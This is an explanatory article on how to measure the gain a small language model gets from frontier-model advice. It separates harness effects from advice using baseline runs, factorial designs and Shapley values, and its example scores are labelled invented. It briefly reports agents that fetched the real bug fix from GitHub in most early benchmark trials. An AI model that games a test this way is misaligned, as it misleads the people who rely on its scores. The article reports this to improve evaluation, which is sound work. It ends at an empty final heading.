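# Measuring how much a small model gains from consulting a frontier model

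## Small models, frontier advisors and harnesses

Consultation uplift is how much a small language model's score on a set of tasks rises when the model can ask a frontier model for advice. "Small" is relative and means the weaker or cheaper model, whose gain is being measured. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at the time of the test. The small model still does all the work, and the frontier model only advises. The uplift can be large. *The advisor strategy* (2026), Anthropic's post launching its tool for such advice, reports that the small model Haiku 4.5 scores 19.7% on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and 41.2% when the larger Opus 4.6 advises it.

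A pair of scores like that does not show how much of the rise came from the larger model. To let a small model consult a larger one, a developer has to change the software around the small model, and those changes alone can raise its score. Most of the difficulty in measuring uplift is in finding the right baseline run to subtract.

### Agents, harnesses and success rates

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a program by itself. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes software that runs in a loop. The software sends the model a task and a list of tools, and the model replies with a request to use one of them, such as running a command or fetching a page. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and gives the model another turn. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

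The harness, or scaffold, is all the software around the model: prompts, tools, memory, turn limits, checks and retries. Its parts do not help every model equally. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes an agent for long tasks whose model, Sonnet 4.5, tended to wrap up work early as it neared its context limit. The engineers added resets that cleared the conversation. The later Opus 4.5 did not stop early, so the resets were no longer needed. A harness's effect measured on one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

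A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed way of grading them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* supplies the usual vocabulary: each attempt at a task is a trial, the full record of a trial is its transcript, and a grader is the logic that scores the result. In SWE-bench Verified, for instance, each task is a real bug report from a popular Python project. The agent edits the code, the grader runs the project's tests, and the trial passes only if the edit fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others. (An "evaluation harness" is something else again, the separate software that hands out tasks, records trials and grades them.)

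The success rate is the share of trials that pass. As Anthropic points out, it measures the model and the harness together. It also varies between runs, because the same model can pass a task in one trial and fail it in the next. Finally, it depends on what counts as an attempt. An agent with an even chance of solving a task will solve it 75% of the time, with no improvement in the model, if the harness allows two independent tries and can recognise a success.

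### One consultation, step by step

The executor is the model that carries out the task, calls the tools and submits the result. The advisor gives guidance but takes no action in the task. A consultation is one request from the executor's run together with the advice returned.

Anthropic released its advisor tool on 9 April 2026. The tool appears in the executor's tool list alongside the command line and the file editor. The developer documentation, *Advisor tool*, illustrates a consultation with a request to write a worker pool with an orderly shutdown in the Go programming language. A worker pool is a program that shares out jobs among several workers running at once.

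1. The executor calls the tool and sends nothing with the call. It cannot put a question or describe its difficulty; it controls only the timing.
2. Anthropic's server runs the advisor model separately, under a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) that Anthropic wrote. The advisor receives the executor's whole transcript: the executor's own system prompt, the tool definitions, the earlier turns, the tool results and whatever text the executor has produced so far in the current turn.
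3. The advisor returns a short text. In the example it recommends a design, names the tricky part, which is the work still in progress at shutdown, and gives the order of operations for dealing with it.
4. The executor continues with the advice in its context.

Anthropic says the advice can be a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. It is typically 400 to 700 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), or 1,400 to 1,800 including the advisor's private reasoning. The server removes that reasoning before returning the advice. Anthropic found that the advisor produced about 4,200 to 5,900 tokens per call on a hard reasoning benchmark when its output length was not capped.

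The advisor has no tools, so it cannot run a test or open a file. It bases its advice on the transcript and what it already knows. The call to the advisor can also fail, for example because the transcript is too long or the service is overloaded. The executor then receives an error message and carries on, so a run with the advisor switched on may contain no advice.

The executor decides when to call the advisor tool. According to Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, the guide for users of its coding agent, Claude models tend to consult before committing to an approach, when an error keeps coming back, and before declaring a task done. Other designs take this decision away from the executor. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) argue that language models are poor at locating their own errors, and they train a separate controller to decide whether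 to consult at set moments: before the executor's next instruction, when progress stalls, and just before delivery. The executor keeps control of the task in both designs.

The advisor can also be the smaller model. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to advise frontier models whose weights they could not change. The words "executor" and "advisor" describe what a model does in a run, so a report of uplift must also identify the model in each role.

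### Routing, delegation and distillation

Developers combine strong and weak models in several other ways, and a gain from one of them is not a gain from consultation.

Routing changes which model does the task. A router may choose the model before work starts, using only the wording of the task. In a cascade, the small model answers first, and a check determines whether the task goes to the frontier model. In both cases, the frontier model does the tasks it receives itself, so its success on them doesn't measure what the small model can do with help. A routed system's score can rise simply because the router sends more tasks to the frontier model.

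In delegation, a large model divides the work among small models and assembles their results. Anthropic presents the advisor strategy as the inverse, since the small model runs the task and does not divide it.

In distillation, developers train the small model on the output or experience of a stronger system, which changes its weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour. Written advice leaves the weights unchanged, so it works even with models that only their developer can retrain. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) notes this advantage and adds that people can read the advice, but the executor has to process it on every call. On the FrontierFinance leaderboard, the advised agent cost 23% more per query than the same agent without advice, but it cost 37% less than the agent's high-effort setting and scored higher.

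What would be left if the frontier model became unavailable tomorrow is a useful way to keep the four apart.

| Arrangement | What the frontier model does | Which model acts in the task | If frontier access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Returns written advice during the task | The small model | The small model keeps its harness and loses the advice |
| Routing | Does the tasks that the router sends to it | Whichever model the router picks | Every task falls to the small model |
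| Delegation | Divides the work and directs other models | Mostly the small models | The small models have no director |
| Distillation | Supplies training material beforehand | The retrained small model | The gain stays in the weights |

Some systems are borderline cases of consultation. Anthropic's coding agent has a mode in which Opus runs the session during planning and then hands over to Sonnet, the next class down. This resembles advice because the weaker model follows a plan from the stronger one, but the stronger model also runs part of the task. Some small models are also trained to ask for help and act on it. Sowietzki and colleagues cite one such software agent, SWE-Protégé. Its gain comes from both consultation and changed weights, and an evaluator would have to run the trained model without the expert to separate the two.

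### What changes when consultation is switched on

Suppose that a developer adds an advisor and the success rate climbs by ten points. The advice is one candidate explanation among several.

The system prompt is usually the first thing to change. For coding tasks, Anthropic offers developers text to put before the executor's instructions. Much of it covers when to consult, but it also includes instructions to look around before writing anything, to save work before the final review, and not to take a passing self-test as proof. A model with no advisor could benefit from all three. Compared with the tool's default wording, a close variant of the version for Haiku raised pass rates by about 7.5 percentage points on an internal coding benchmark but lowered performance by about 4 points on a web-research benchmark. The advisor was available under both wordings, so these figures combine the effects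 of better instructions and more frequent advice.

A prompt edit alone can raise a model's score by as much as people credit to advice. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, describes an automated search for a cheaper customer-support agent. Sonnet 5 handled 88.9% of the training tickets correctly. After the search added routing rules and a cross-reference about refund limits to the prompt, the same model reached 98.9% at the same cost, with no advisor involved. The search drew those rules from tickets that Sonnet had failed, so the ten-point gain probably overstates how much they would help on new tickets.

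Adding an advisor also changes the tool list and the prompt, because the advisor tool comes with a description that encourages the executor to call it near the start of complex tasks and when it has difficulty. Developers who build a consultation system often add other tools at the same time, and these have their own effects. Anthropic reports that giving Sonnet 4.5 a folder for notes raised its score on BrowseComp-Plus from 60.4% to 67.2%.

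Consultation may lengthen or shorten a run. Asawa and colleagues paired Gemini 2.5 Flash, as executor, with an untrained advisor instructed to save steps. The average run on their software tasks fell from 19.1 steps to 13.7, but the share of issues resolved also fell, from 61.2% to 52.6%. After the advisor was trained, runs stayed almost as short (14.4 steps) and the resolve rate returned to 61.2%. If a harness caps the number of turns, an advisor that shortens runs will also let the executor finish some tasks that would have hit the cap, while one that adds turns will cause some tasks to hit it.

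The total computation in an advised run includes everything the advisor reads and writes, plus any extra work the advice prompts the executor to do. Models often do better with more computation, so a small model working alone might close part of the gap with the advised run if it spent the same amount on its own reasoning. Anthropic's interface lists the advisor's tokens separately from the headline token counts, which cover only the executor. An evaluator who reads only the headline counts will therefore underestimate how much computation an advised run used.

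A consultation also makes the executor review its work. Before it commits to a plan or declares itself finished, it goes back over the task with new text. This second look may catch an error whatever the text contains, but it may also do harm. On a tax-calculation task, Asawa and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini make a first attempt, receive comments from an untrained advisor and revise. Accuracy dropped from 64.8% to 52.0%. The test set had only 25 cases and the comments were poor, so the result does not measure the effect of the pause alone, but it shows that a round of review can hurt. The harness's contribution to a gain may therefore be negative, in which case the raw difference understates what good advice contributed.

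The advisor may also supply the finished answer. It reads the entire transcript, and nothing in the mechanism stops it from writing out the solution. On a question-answering benchmark, the solution may be a name or a date, which fits easily into 700 tokens, as does a small code fix. If the executor copies the solution, the score reflects the frontier model's ability to solve the task. Unlike the other gains in this list, this one does come from the frontier model, but it is closer to routing the task to that model than to guiding the executor. Researchers can check for this by reading the advice, except when it is encrypted. Anthropic encrypts the advice of its newest Opus models so that only its own server can decode it, while Opus 4.8 returns plain text.

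### Who needs the measurement

Developers need this measurement to choose a configuration. In the procedure from *Cost Optimization on the Claude API* (Lehrburger, 2026), they first get an agent working on a capable model and record its pass rate and cost per task, then later look for the cheapest model that still meets the quality bar. A small model with a frontier advisor is an attractive candidate. Anthropic, which sells both models, reports in *Claude models explained* that Sonnet 5 with the more capable Fable 5 as advisor scores within 10% of Fable 5 alone on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, at 63% of the price.

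Even if a developer on a budget only needs the whole configuration to pass, the source of a gain matters when one part costs money. If the new prompt produced most of the improvement, the developer can keep the prompt and stop paying for the advisor.

Evaluators want to know how much access to a frontier model adds for someone who already has a small one. That person may run an openly available model on their own machines and can write or download a harness, and no company can withdraw either. A frontier developer can refuse only the advice. To assess misuse risk, evaluators therefore need to measure the gain over a small model that already has a good harness.

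Anthropic recommends three runs for developers trying out the advisor tool: Sonnet alone, Sonnet with an Opus advisor, and Opus alone. These are enough to compare prices and scores. They separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the software only if the "Sonnet alone" run keeps every other part of the advised set-up, including its prompt, tools, limits and pauses. A run with the small model in the full harness and no advice from another model is a harness-only run.

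## The runs to compare and what each difference measures

Finding where a gain comes from takes up to five runs, all on the same tasks with the same grader. The success rates in this table are invented examples.

| Run | Executor | Advisor | Success rate (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | Small model, minimal software | None | 20% |
| Harness-only | Small model, full harness | None | 35% |
| Same-model advice | Small model, full harness | Another copy of the small model | 40% |
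| Frontier advice | Small model, full harness | Frontier model | 52% |
| Frontier-alone | Frontier model, full harness | None | 70% |

In the bare run, the small model has only what it needs to attempt the task. For a coding problem, that might be the loop, a command line and a plain statement of the bug. The same-model advice run uses the full harness, with a second copy of the small model as the advisor. The next run replaces that copy with the frontier model and keeps the advisor's instructions, view of the transcript and length limit the same. In the last run, the frontier model does the whole task itself.

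### What the differences mean

The harness-only run scores 15 points higher than the bare run. This difference measures the effect of the software on a small model that gets no help. Same-model advice adds another 5 points, the effect of consulting an advisor no more capable than the executor. That effect includes the extra computation, the pause and a fresh reading of the transcript, which placebo advice can help separate. Replacing the small advisor with the frontier model adds 12 points, the effect of a stronger advisor when the executor already has a way to get advice.

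The three parts sum to the total gain of 32 points whatever the middle runs score, because each middle score is added once and subtracted once. The sum is therefore not evidence that an evaluator has designed the runs well.

The difference between two runs measures the effect of one change only if nothing else differs between them. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on a benchmark of general-assistant tasks. Starace had planned to give all three the same tools, but the baseline scaffold kept its own set, which had a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. Starace acknowledges that any comparison with that baseline therefore mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. Another scaffold had separate planning and execution phases, and Starace used the same model for both. Using a second model would have mixed the effect of the scaffold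 with the effect of combining models. A run with same-model advice keeps those two effects separate in the same way.

The 5 points for the act of consulting could easily have been much larger, or negative. In *Apodex Discovery*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave agents a reviewer that ran on the agent's own model and saw only the task description and the transcript. On a task in filtering training data, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 0.215 to 0.523 out of 1. On a different task in the same family, Opus 4.8's score rose from 0.442 to 0.507. These are averages over a handful of cases, each run once, so the sizes of the gains are rough. An evaluator who had used a frontier model as the reviewer and skipped the same-model run would have credited the whole gain to the frontier model.

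*AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on a set of telecom customer-service tasks. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded on 91.5% of them alone and on 83.6% when a second copy of itself gave advice. If a frontier advisor had brought the score back to 91.5%, the uplift over the harness-only run would have been zero, even though replacing the copy with the frontier advisor would have added almost 8 points.

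### Three answers from one set of scores

With the invented scores, the "uplift" from frontier advice depends on the baseline. It is 32 points over the bare run, 17 over the harness-only run, and 12 over the run with same-model advice.

The three figures measure different things. The 32 points are the gain from adding both the harness and access to the frontier model. The 17 points are the gain from adding the frontier model when the harness is already in place, which is what "consultation uplift" usually means. The 12 points are the part of that 17-point gain that consulting a second copy of the small model could not have supplied. An uplift figure is therefore incomplete unless the evaluator says which run was subtracted.

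The gain calculated from published scores can depend just as much on the choice of control. Agrawal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to advise larger ones, and tested it on BFCL-v3, a benchmark in which a model calls software tools over several turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 54.9% with no advisor, 58.0% after an automated search had improved its prompt, 60.4% with its own untrained copy as advisor, and 63.1% with the trained advisor. The trained advisor therefore adds 8.2, 5.1 or 2.7 points, depending on the control. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as executor, the gains over the same three controls are 10.0, 8.4 and 8.6 points, so the choice matters much less.

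Few studies include all five runs. Sowietzki and colleagues compare against executor-only and advisor-only runs, keeping the models and the workflow fixed between conditions. Their executor-only run already includes the workflow software, so it serves as a harness-only run. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Flash solved 18.0% of the tasks in that run and 48.0% with advice from Gemini 3.1 Pro at moments that a trained controller chose. The 30-point difference corresponds to the 17 in the invented example. Without a same-model run, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from consulting and how much from the advisor's strength.

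### Turning the harness and the advice on separately

The sequence of runs from bare to frontier advice adds the harness first and the advice second. Reversing that order might change the share of the gain attributed to each. To find out, an evaluator needs one more run, with consultation but without the rest of the harness. This run completes a two-by-two factorial design, which tests every combination of two factors being off or on. The scores for this design are again invented.

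| | Consultation off | Consultation on | Gain from consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness off | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Harness on | 35% | 52% | 17 points |
| Gain from harness | 15 points | 22 points | |

Frontier advice is worth 10 points to the bare model and 17 to the model in its harness. The difference of 7 points is the interaction. It can also be computed from the other side, since the harness is worth 15 points without advice and 22 with it. In general:

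interaction = both − harness only − consultation only + neither = 52 − 35 − 30 + 20 = 7

A positive interaction means the two parts together achieve more than the sum of their separate gains, plausibly because a harness with a test runner lets the small model try a suggestion and discard it if it fails. A negative interaction means the parts overlap. For example, if the harness prompt already tells the model to look around before it edits anything, the same advice from the advisor adds nothing.

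Both patterns appear when researchers vary parts of a harness. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents in simulated workspaces, makes a two-by-two comparison of two pieces of scaffolding, "skills" and "meta". For the more capable models, either piece alone raised the success rate from near zero to between 55% and 60%, and adding the second helped little. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in one harness, the interaction was −51 points, so whichever piece a developer added first would have seemed responsible for nearly all the gain. With the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in the same harness, the interaction was only −9 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. *ClawsBench* attributes the overlap in the stronger models to the difficulty of the remaining tasks, which neither piece could help with.

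An interaction can even reverse the sign of an effect. Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 a page of general guidance for a class of problem. On the same task, the score rose by 0.115 in the OpenHands harness and fell by 0.045 in Claude Code, where the model had scored higher without the guidance. The drop is small for so few runs and may be chance. Still, a single figure for the effect of the guidance would describe neither harness well. The same concern applies to advice from a frontier model, which is also text used inside a particular harness.

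The size of an interaction depends on the scale. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, notes that an effect can be expressed as a difference or a ratio, and that the two imply different models of how causes combine. In the invented example, consultation multiplies the success rate by 1.50 without the harness (30/20) and by 1.49 with it (52/35), so there is almost no interaction on the ratio scale. In points, the gain is 10 without the harness and 17 with it, an interaction of 7. Points are easier to interpret when the question is how many more tasks succeed, but a report of "no interaction" means little unless it gives the scale.

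The consultation-only run can also be hard to define. Even a bare model needs a channel for advice, so "harness off" has to mean only the minimal loop plus that channel. In a system like that of Sowietzki and colleagues, where a controller in the workflow decides when to consult, removing the workflow also removes the trigger. An evaluator would have to substitute a simple rule, such as one consultation at the start, and the 10 points would then partly measure the effect of that rule.

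### Dividing the interaction

The 7-point interaction belongs to neither the harness nor consultation alone. If the harness is added first, the 7 points count toward consultation, and the split is 15 for the harness and 17 for consultation. If consultation is added first, they count toward the harness, and the split is 22 and 10. Some researchers assign the interaction to one part by convention. *MedicalHarness* (2026) separates the variation in scores on medical tasks into parts due to the model, the harness, their interaction and repeated runs, and includes the interaction in the "harness share" it reports.

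The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, averages over all the orders in which the parts could have arrived. With two parts there are two orders:

- consultation: (17 + 10) / 2 = 13.5 points
- harness: (15 + 22) / 2 = 18.5 points

The credits again sum to 32, and each part has received half of the interaction. For more than two parts, the general formula, which *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies to teams of agents, is

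φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of parts, S is any set of parts that does not include part i, |S| is the number of parts in S, and v is the system's score with only a given set of parts. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. The second is the gain when part i joins S. With two parts, the fraction is one half whether S is empty or contains the other part.

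The method needs a score for every combination. *Who's the MVP?* (2025) proposed it for the modules of a language-model agent. It starts with a default version of each module and swaps in test versions in all combinations. Using a default version helps when a module cannot be switched off. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran all 32 combinations of five components (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection). Each additional component would have doubled the number of runs.

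With Llama-3.1-8B on questions that require facts from several articles, Liu credits tool use with 0.177 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than any other component. Planning lowered the scores of the agents to which Liu added it by an average of 0.029. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 0.072 but raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score by the same amount. Each of these two results comes from a single series of runs.

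Liu's results for school mathematics show how much an averaged credit can differ from a component's effect in a particular system. Removing planning from the full five-component agent raised its accuracy on 100 questions from 24% to 42%, a gain of 18 points. A developer who read only the Shapley value of planning, −0.057, would expect a gain of about 6 points.

### Choosing which effect to report

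Statisticians who design medical trials met this problem long ago, since a two-by-two trial can test two drugs on one group of patients. Kahan, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands for factorial trials*, argue that "the effect of treatment A" is not a well-defined quantity in such a trial until the researchers say what happens with treatment B. They distinguish four effects, which carry over directly to consultation:

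- The effect without the other treatment is 10 points. It applies to a user who has only the bare model.
- The effect with the other treatment is 17 points. It applies to a user who already has the harness.
- The effect of both together, against neither, is 32 points. It applies to someone deciding whether to adopt the whole system.
- The effect under usual practice is an average over the people concerned, some of whom have the other treatment. If 80% of them have a good harness, it is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 17 = 15.6 points.

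The last calculation assumes that access to the advisor does not affect whether people build a harness. In that calculation, the Shapley value of 13.5 is the usual-practice effect when exactly half of the users have the harness, but there is rarely a reason to think that half of them do.

For a particular deployment, the right quantity is the advisor's effect inside the harness actually in use. A developer who has built the harness and is deciding whether to keep paying for the advisor would lose 17 points by dropping it. No two runs in the table differ by 13.5 points, so nobody will observe that change by switching the advisor on or off. The effect inside the harness is also the right quantity for an evaluator asking what a frontier company could withhold from people who already have a good harness.

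An averaged split makes sense when there is no reason to add one part before the others. A laboratory might use it to divide credit between the teams that built the harness and the advisor, or to decide which of several components deserves more work before the rest of the design is fixed. It is also a compact way to compare contributions across versions of a system. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions (2026)* computed Shapley values for agents of different sizes that bid for tasks, with and without a shared memory. The memory lowered the largest agent's value and generally raised those of the smaller agents. So the credit a strong model receives under this rule still depends on the rest of the harness.

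Averaging also estimates the effect of consultation more precisely than comparing two of the four runs, because it uses all the data. The two runs with consultation have a mean of 41% and the two without it have a mean of 27.5%, so the difference is again 13.5 points. This difference estimates the effect both inside and outside the harness if the factors do not interact, but if they do, it estimates a quantity that Kahan and colleagues call "usually not of direct interest".

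A trial of two drugs for infections around the lung, DNase and tPA, shows the danger of pooling. The pooled analysis put the odds of referral for surgery 2.44 times as high with DNase as without it. The ratio was 3.46 among patients who did not receive tPA and 0.65 among those who did, which would mean that DNase helped the second group. The range of uncertainty around 0.65 ran from 0.10 to 4.09, so the trial could not settle whether DNase helped these patients, but the pooled figure alone would have hidden the possibility.

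Kahan and colleagues advise against testing for an interaction and then choosing the analysis based on the result, because this is biased and most trials are too small to detect an interaction reliably. They prefer to choose the effect of interest beforehand and report the interaction and its uncertainty alongside it. The *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* asks researchers to state whether each effect applies in the presence or absence of the other factor. For most measurements of consultation uplift, the phrase "in the deployed harness" is enough.

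### Why frontier-alone is a reference point

In the invented example, the frontier-alone run scores 70%, 18 points above the small model with frontier advice. This difference shows how much more the frontier model achieves when it does the work itself. Some of it may reflect advice that the small model did not follow, and some may reflect skill that a few hundred words of advice cannot convey. The frontier-alone score is also used to calculate the gap recovered, which here is 17 of the 35 points between the harness-only and frontier-alone runs.

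In practice, advised runs often stay below the 70%. Every advised configuration that Sowietzki and colleagues tested had a lower average success rate than the advisor working alone, on all three of their benchmarks. But the design doesn't make the 70% an upper limit on what consultation can achieve.

Two models fail on different tasks, so together they may solve more than the better one does alone. Suppose the frontier model solves 70 of 100 tasks and the small model in its harness solves 35, including 10 that the frontier model fails. If the pair solved every task that either model can solve alone, it would score 80. In tests by Agrawal and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 did better with the trained Qwen3-8B advisor than alone, although Sonnet is much the stronger model. In frontier consultation the stronger model gives the advice, whereas here the weaker one did, and it had trained on tasks from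 the same benchmark. The result therefore shows only that a pair can outperform its better member.

The 70% is also a score for one set-up. A model's score can shift by many points depending on the software it runs in, called a harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness (2026)* cites 45.9% and 55.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro in two harnesses. A harness that developers have tuned for a small model may lower a frontier model's score by adding instructions it does not need. The frontier model in this run also has no advisor. Sonnet 4.6 gained 5.5 points on BFCL-v3 when advised by a copy of itself, so a frontier model advised by its own copy might well score above its frontier-alone result.

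For the same reason, when an advised system beats a frontier model, the advice may not be the cause. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* reports that an agent with a small trained advisor scored 56.6% on the FrontierFinance leaderboard, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 55.9%. The agent ran in a proprietary harness built for financial research, while Fable ran in an open-source one. Without advice, the agent scored 52.9% in the same harness, so the advice accounts for 3.7 points. The comparison with Fable combines the effects of different models, different harnesses and the advice.

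## How much a harness changes scores without any consultation

In the invented example, the harness added 15 points to the score of a small model that received no advice. In real experiments, changing only the harness has shifted a model's score by anywhere from about zero to more than 80 points on a 100-point scale. Much of that range comes from which harnesses the researchers compared. Some swapped one mature harness for another, while others compared a harness built for very small models with harnesses that such models could barely operate.

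### Twenty-eight points within one model

Starace registered the hypotheses and the analysis of the GAIA comparison before collecting data. Five models attempted 53 easier and 86 harder questions, three times each, in three harnesses. The baseline was ReAct, a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool. In the planner-actor-rater harness, the same model writes a short plan, carries it out with tools, and then judges the answer. In the planner-then-executor harness, the model writes a detailed plan without tools and then follows it from a fresh prompt.

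These are the success rates on the harder questions, leaving out attempts that ended because of a fault in Anthropic's interface:

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

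Opus has the widest gap, 28 points between ReAct and planner-actor-rater (95% interval 21 to 36). The size of the gap depends on how one counts the 43 of Opus's 258 planner-actor-rater attempts that the fault cut short. It is 14 points (7 to 22) if they all count as failures and about 31 if they all count as successes. The ReAct baseline also had different tools, so none of these figures isolates the effect of the loop.

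The two planning harnesses had identical tools, which makes the comparison between them cleaner. Opus scored almost the same in both (a difference of 1 point, interval −4 to 7). Haiku, the weakest of the five models, scored 26 points higher in planner-actor-rater (interval 17 to 36), and its gap on the easier questions was 25 points. Haiku may write poor plans and be unable to recover from them, whereas a rater sends bad answers back, but Starace did not test for a cause. Gemini, by contrast, scored 11 points higher with the fixed plan.

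On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap in scores between harnesses, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their harness. But when only the two harnesses with the same tools are compared, Haiku is far more sensitive than Opus. Which model looks "harness-sensitive" therefore depends on which harnesses the evaluator chose.

### Small effects on average

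A much larger evaluation, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), found that the model affected scores far more than the harness did. The researchers ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, with three trials per task. Each model ran in Terminus-2, a harness that works with models from any developer, and in its developer's own command-line agent (Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI). The researchers estimated an average effect for each model and each harness, adjusting for benchmark difficulty. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model effects spanned 0.451, which is 5.2 times the 0.087 spanned by the harness effects.

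That ratio depends on which models and harnesses were tested. The models ranged widely in ability, from GPT-5 nano to Opus 4.6, while all four harnesses were complete agents that capable models can use. A narrower range of models or a very sparse harness would probably have lowered the ratio. The study also never ran the same model in both Claude Code and Codex, so those two can only be compared indirectly, by comparing each with Terminus-2.

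*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tests whether changing the harness alters a score more than rerunning the same harness does. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. All seven attempted the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted a pool of 447 others. Liu and Han cut off web access after discovering that the agent had fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of early trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models.

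No harness was consistently best. On the 45 hard tasks, each of the three harnesses scored highest with two models, and two harnesses tied on the seventh. Averaged over the seven models, no two harnesses differed by more than 1.5 points, and the 95% interval for every difference included zero. At the median, changing the harness flipped the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning with the same harness. On the larger pool, the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between two harnesses on one model.

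Two of the exceptions go in opposite directions. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger pool, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 and 9 points. The deficit coincided with replies that were cut off at the output limit, which OpenCode does not prompt the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode passed 27 of 45 in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20, an average lead of 14 points for OpenCode. These interactions between model and harness largely cancel in an average over models, so the average effect can be close to zero even though the choice of harness matters a great deal to someone using one particular model.

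Uplift is specific to one small model in one harness, so an evaluator can't isolate the effect of advice by subtracting either study's average from an advised score. Both studies also compare harnesses with each other, and neither includes a bare run. They show that competent harnesses are often interchangeable for capable models, but any of them could still add a lot over minimal software.

A harness can also score poorly because it was installed poorly. Liu and Han cite an earlier comparison in which one harness's score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% once the researchers connected it to the benchmark properly. An evaluator who sets up the advised run carefully but strips down the baseline hastily could produce this kind of gap even if the advice didn't help.

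### Very small models

*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested four models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, far smaller than the smallest models in Liu and Han's study, which have 27 and 35 billion. All four run on a consumer graphics card. Each model was tested in five harnesses on 18 tasks that required it to produce finished files, which a program scored from 0 to 1. Mingbird, Wang and Huang's own harness, had the highest average score at every model size. Its lead ranged from 0.075 over the strongest rival at 4.7 billion parameters to 0.819 over the weakest rival.

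There are several reasons to discount the larger figure. Mingbird is designed for small models on Windows, whereas two of the rival products are designed for large cloud models and Unix shells. One harness requires a reply format that none of the small models could produce, which widens the spread regardless of its other features. Wang and Huang had registered only four comparisons in advance, one at each model size against a harness called goose. Two of them, at 0.75 and 4.7 billion parameters, held up after correction for multiple testing.

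The harnesses differ mostly in how often a run produces any of the required files. Of 357 usable runs, 127 produced none, and 85 of those ended normally, with no crash to signal a failure. The share of runs that produced none was 6% in Mingbird and 69% in mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han used the same version of mini-SWE-agent, and on their hard tasks it was the best of three harnesses for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which passed 15 and 13 of 45 tasks in it and no more than 11 in the others. A plain command line evidently suits models that can keep to the required format, though other models may never complete a first action.

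In their earlier paper, *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) report that a Gemma model of about 2 billion parameters scored 0.821 in the Mingbird harness and 0.271 in the best of three rival harnesses. Of its 54 runs in the rival harnesses, 53 stopped within two minutes, although the time budget was at least ninety minutes. In one rival harness, 21 of the 72 runs across all four models tested ended without a single tool call. Scores like these measure whether the model got started and reveal very little about whether it could have done the task.

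Switching off parts of a harness can show which ones a small model needs, but the results so far are mixed. At 0.75 billion parameters, removing one rule that blocks repeated actions lowered the score by 0.411 and left eight of the 18 tasks with no file. Mingbird's central feature is a set of checks that reject a claim of completion when files are missing or wrong. In the comparison across sizes, switching those checks off changed the average by at most 0.117, and every interval included zero. In the earlier paper, five of the six checks added 0.152 (0.064 to 0.246). Putting the same instruction in the task text instead did not close that gap, so enforcing a rule is not equivalent to asking the model to follow it.

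Repetition and weak checking are also common faults in somewhat larger models. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two 9-billion-parameter models with the much stronger GLM-5.2 on command-line tasks. All three failed in similar ways, but the small models more often repeated steps, ignored part of the specification or skipped verification. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts but judged 31 of the 32 successful, so a harness that relies on such a model to judge its own work would accept almost all of its failures.

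The same study shows how much retries can raise a score. On TBLite, a set of 100 command-line tasks, Qwen3.5-9B passed 42.0% in a single attempt. When it made 32 attempts at each task and picked the one it judged best, it passed 54.2%, a gain of 12 points without help from another model. When GLM-5.2, the frontier model, picked from the same attempts, the pass rate rose to 64.6%. An evaluator who compared only the first and last of these scores would credit the frontier model with a gain of 23 points, although the small model can get more than half of that by itself.

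### Harnesses written by frontier models

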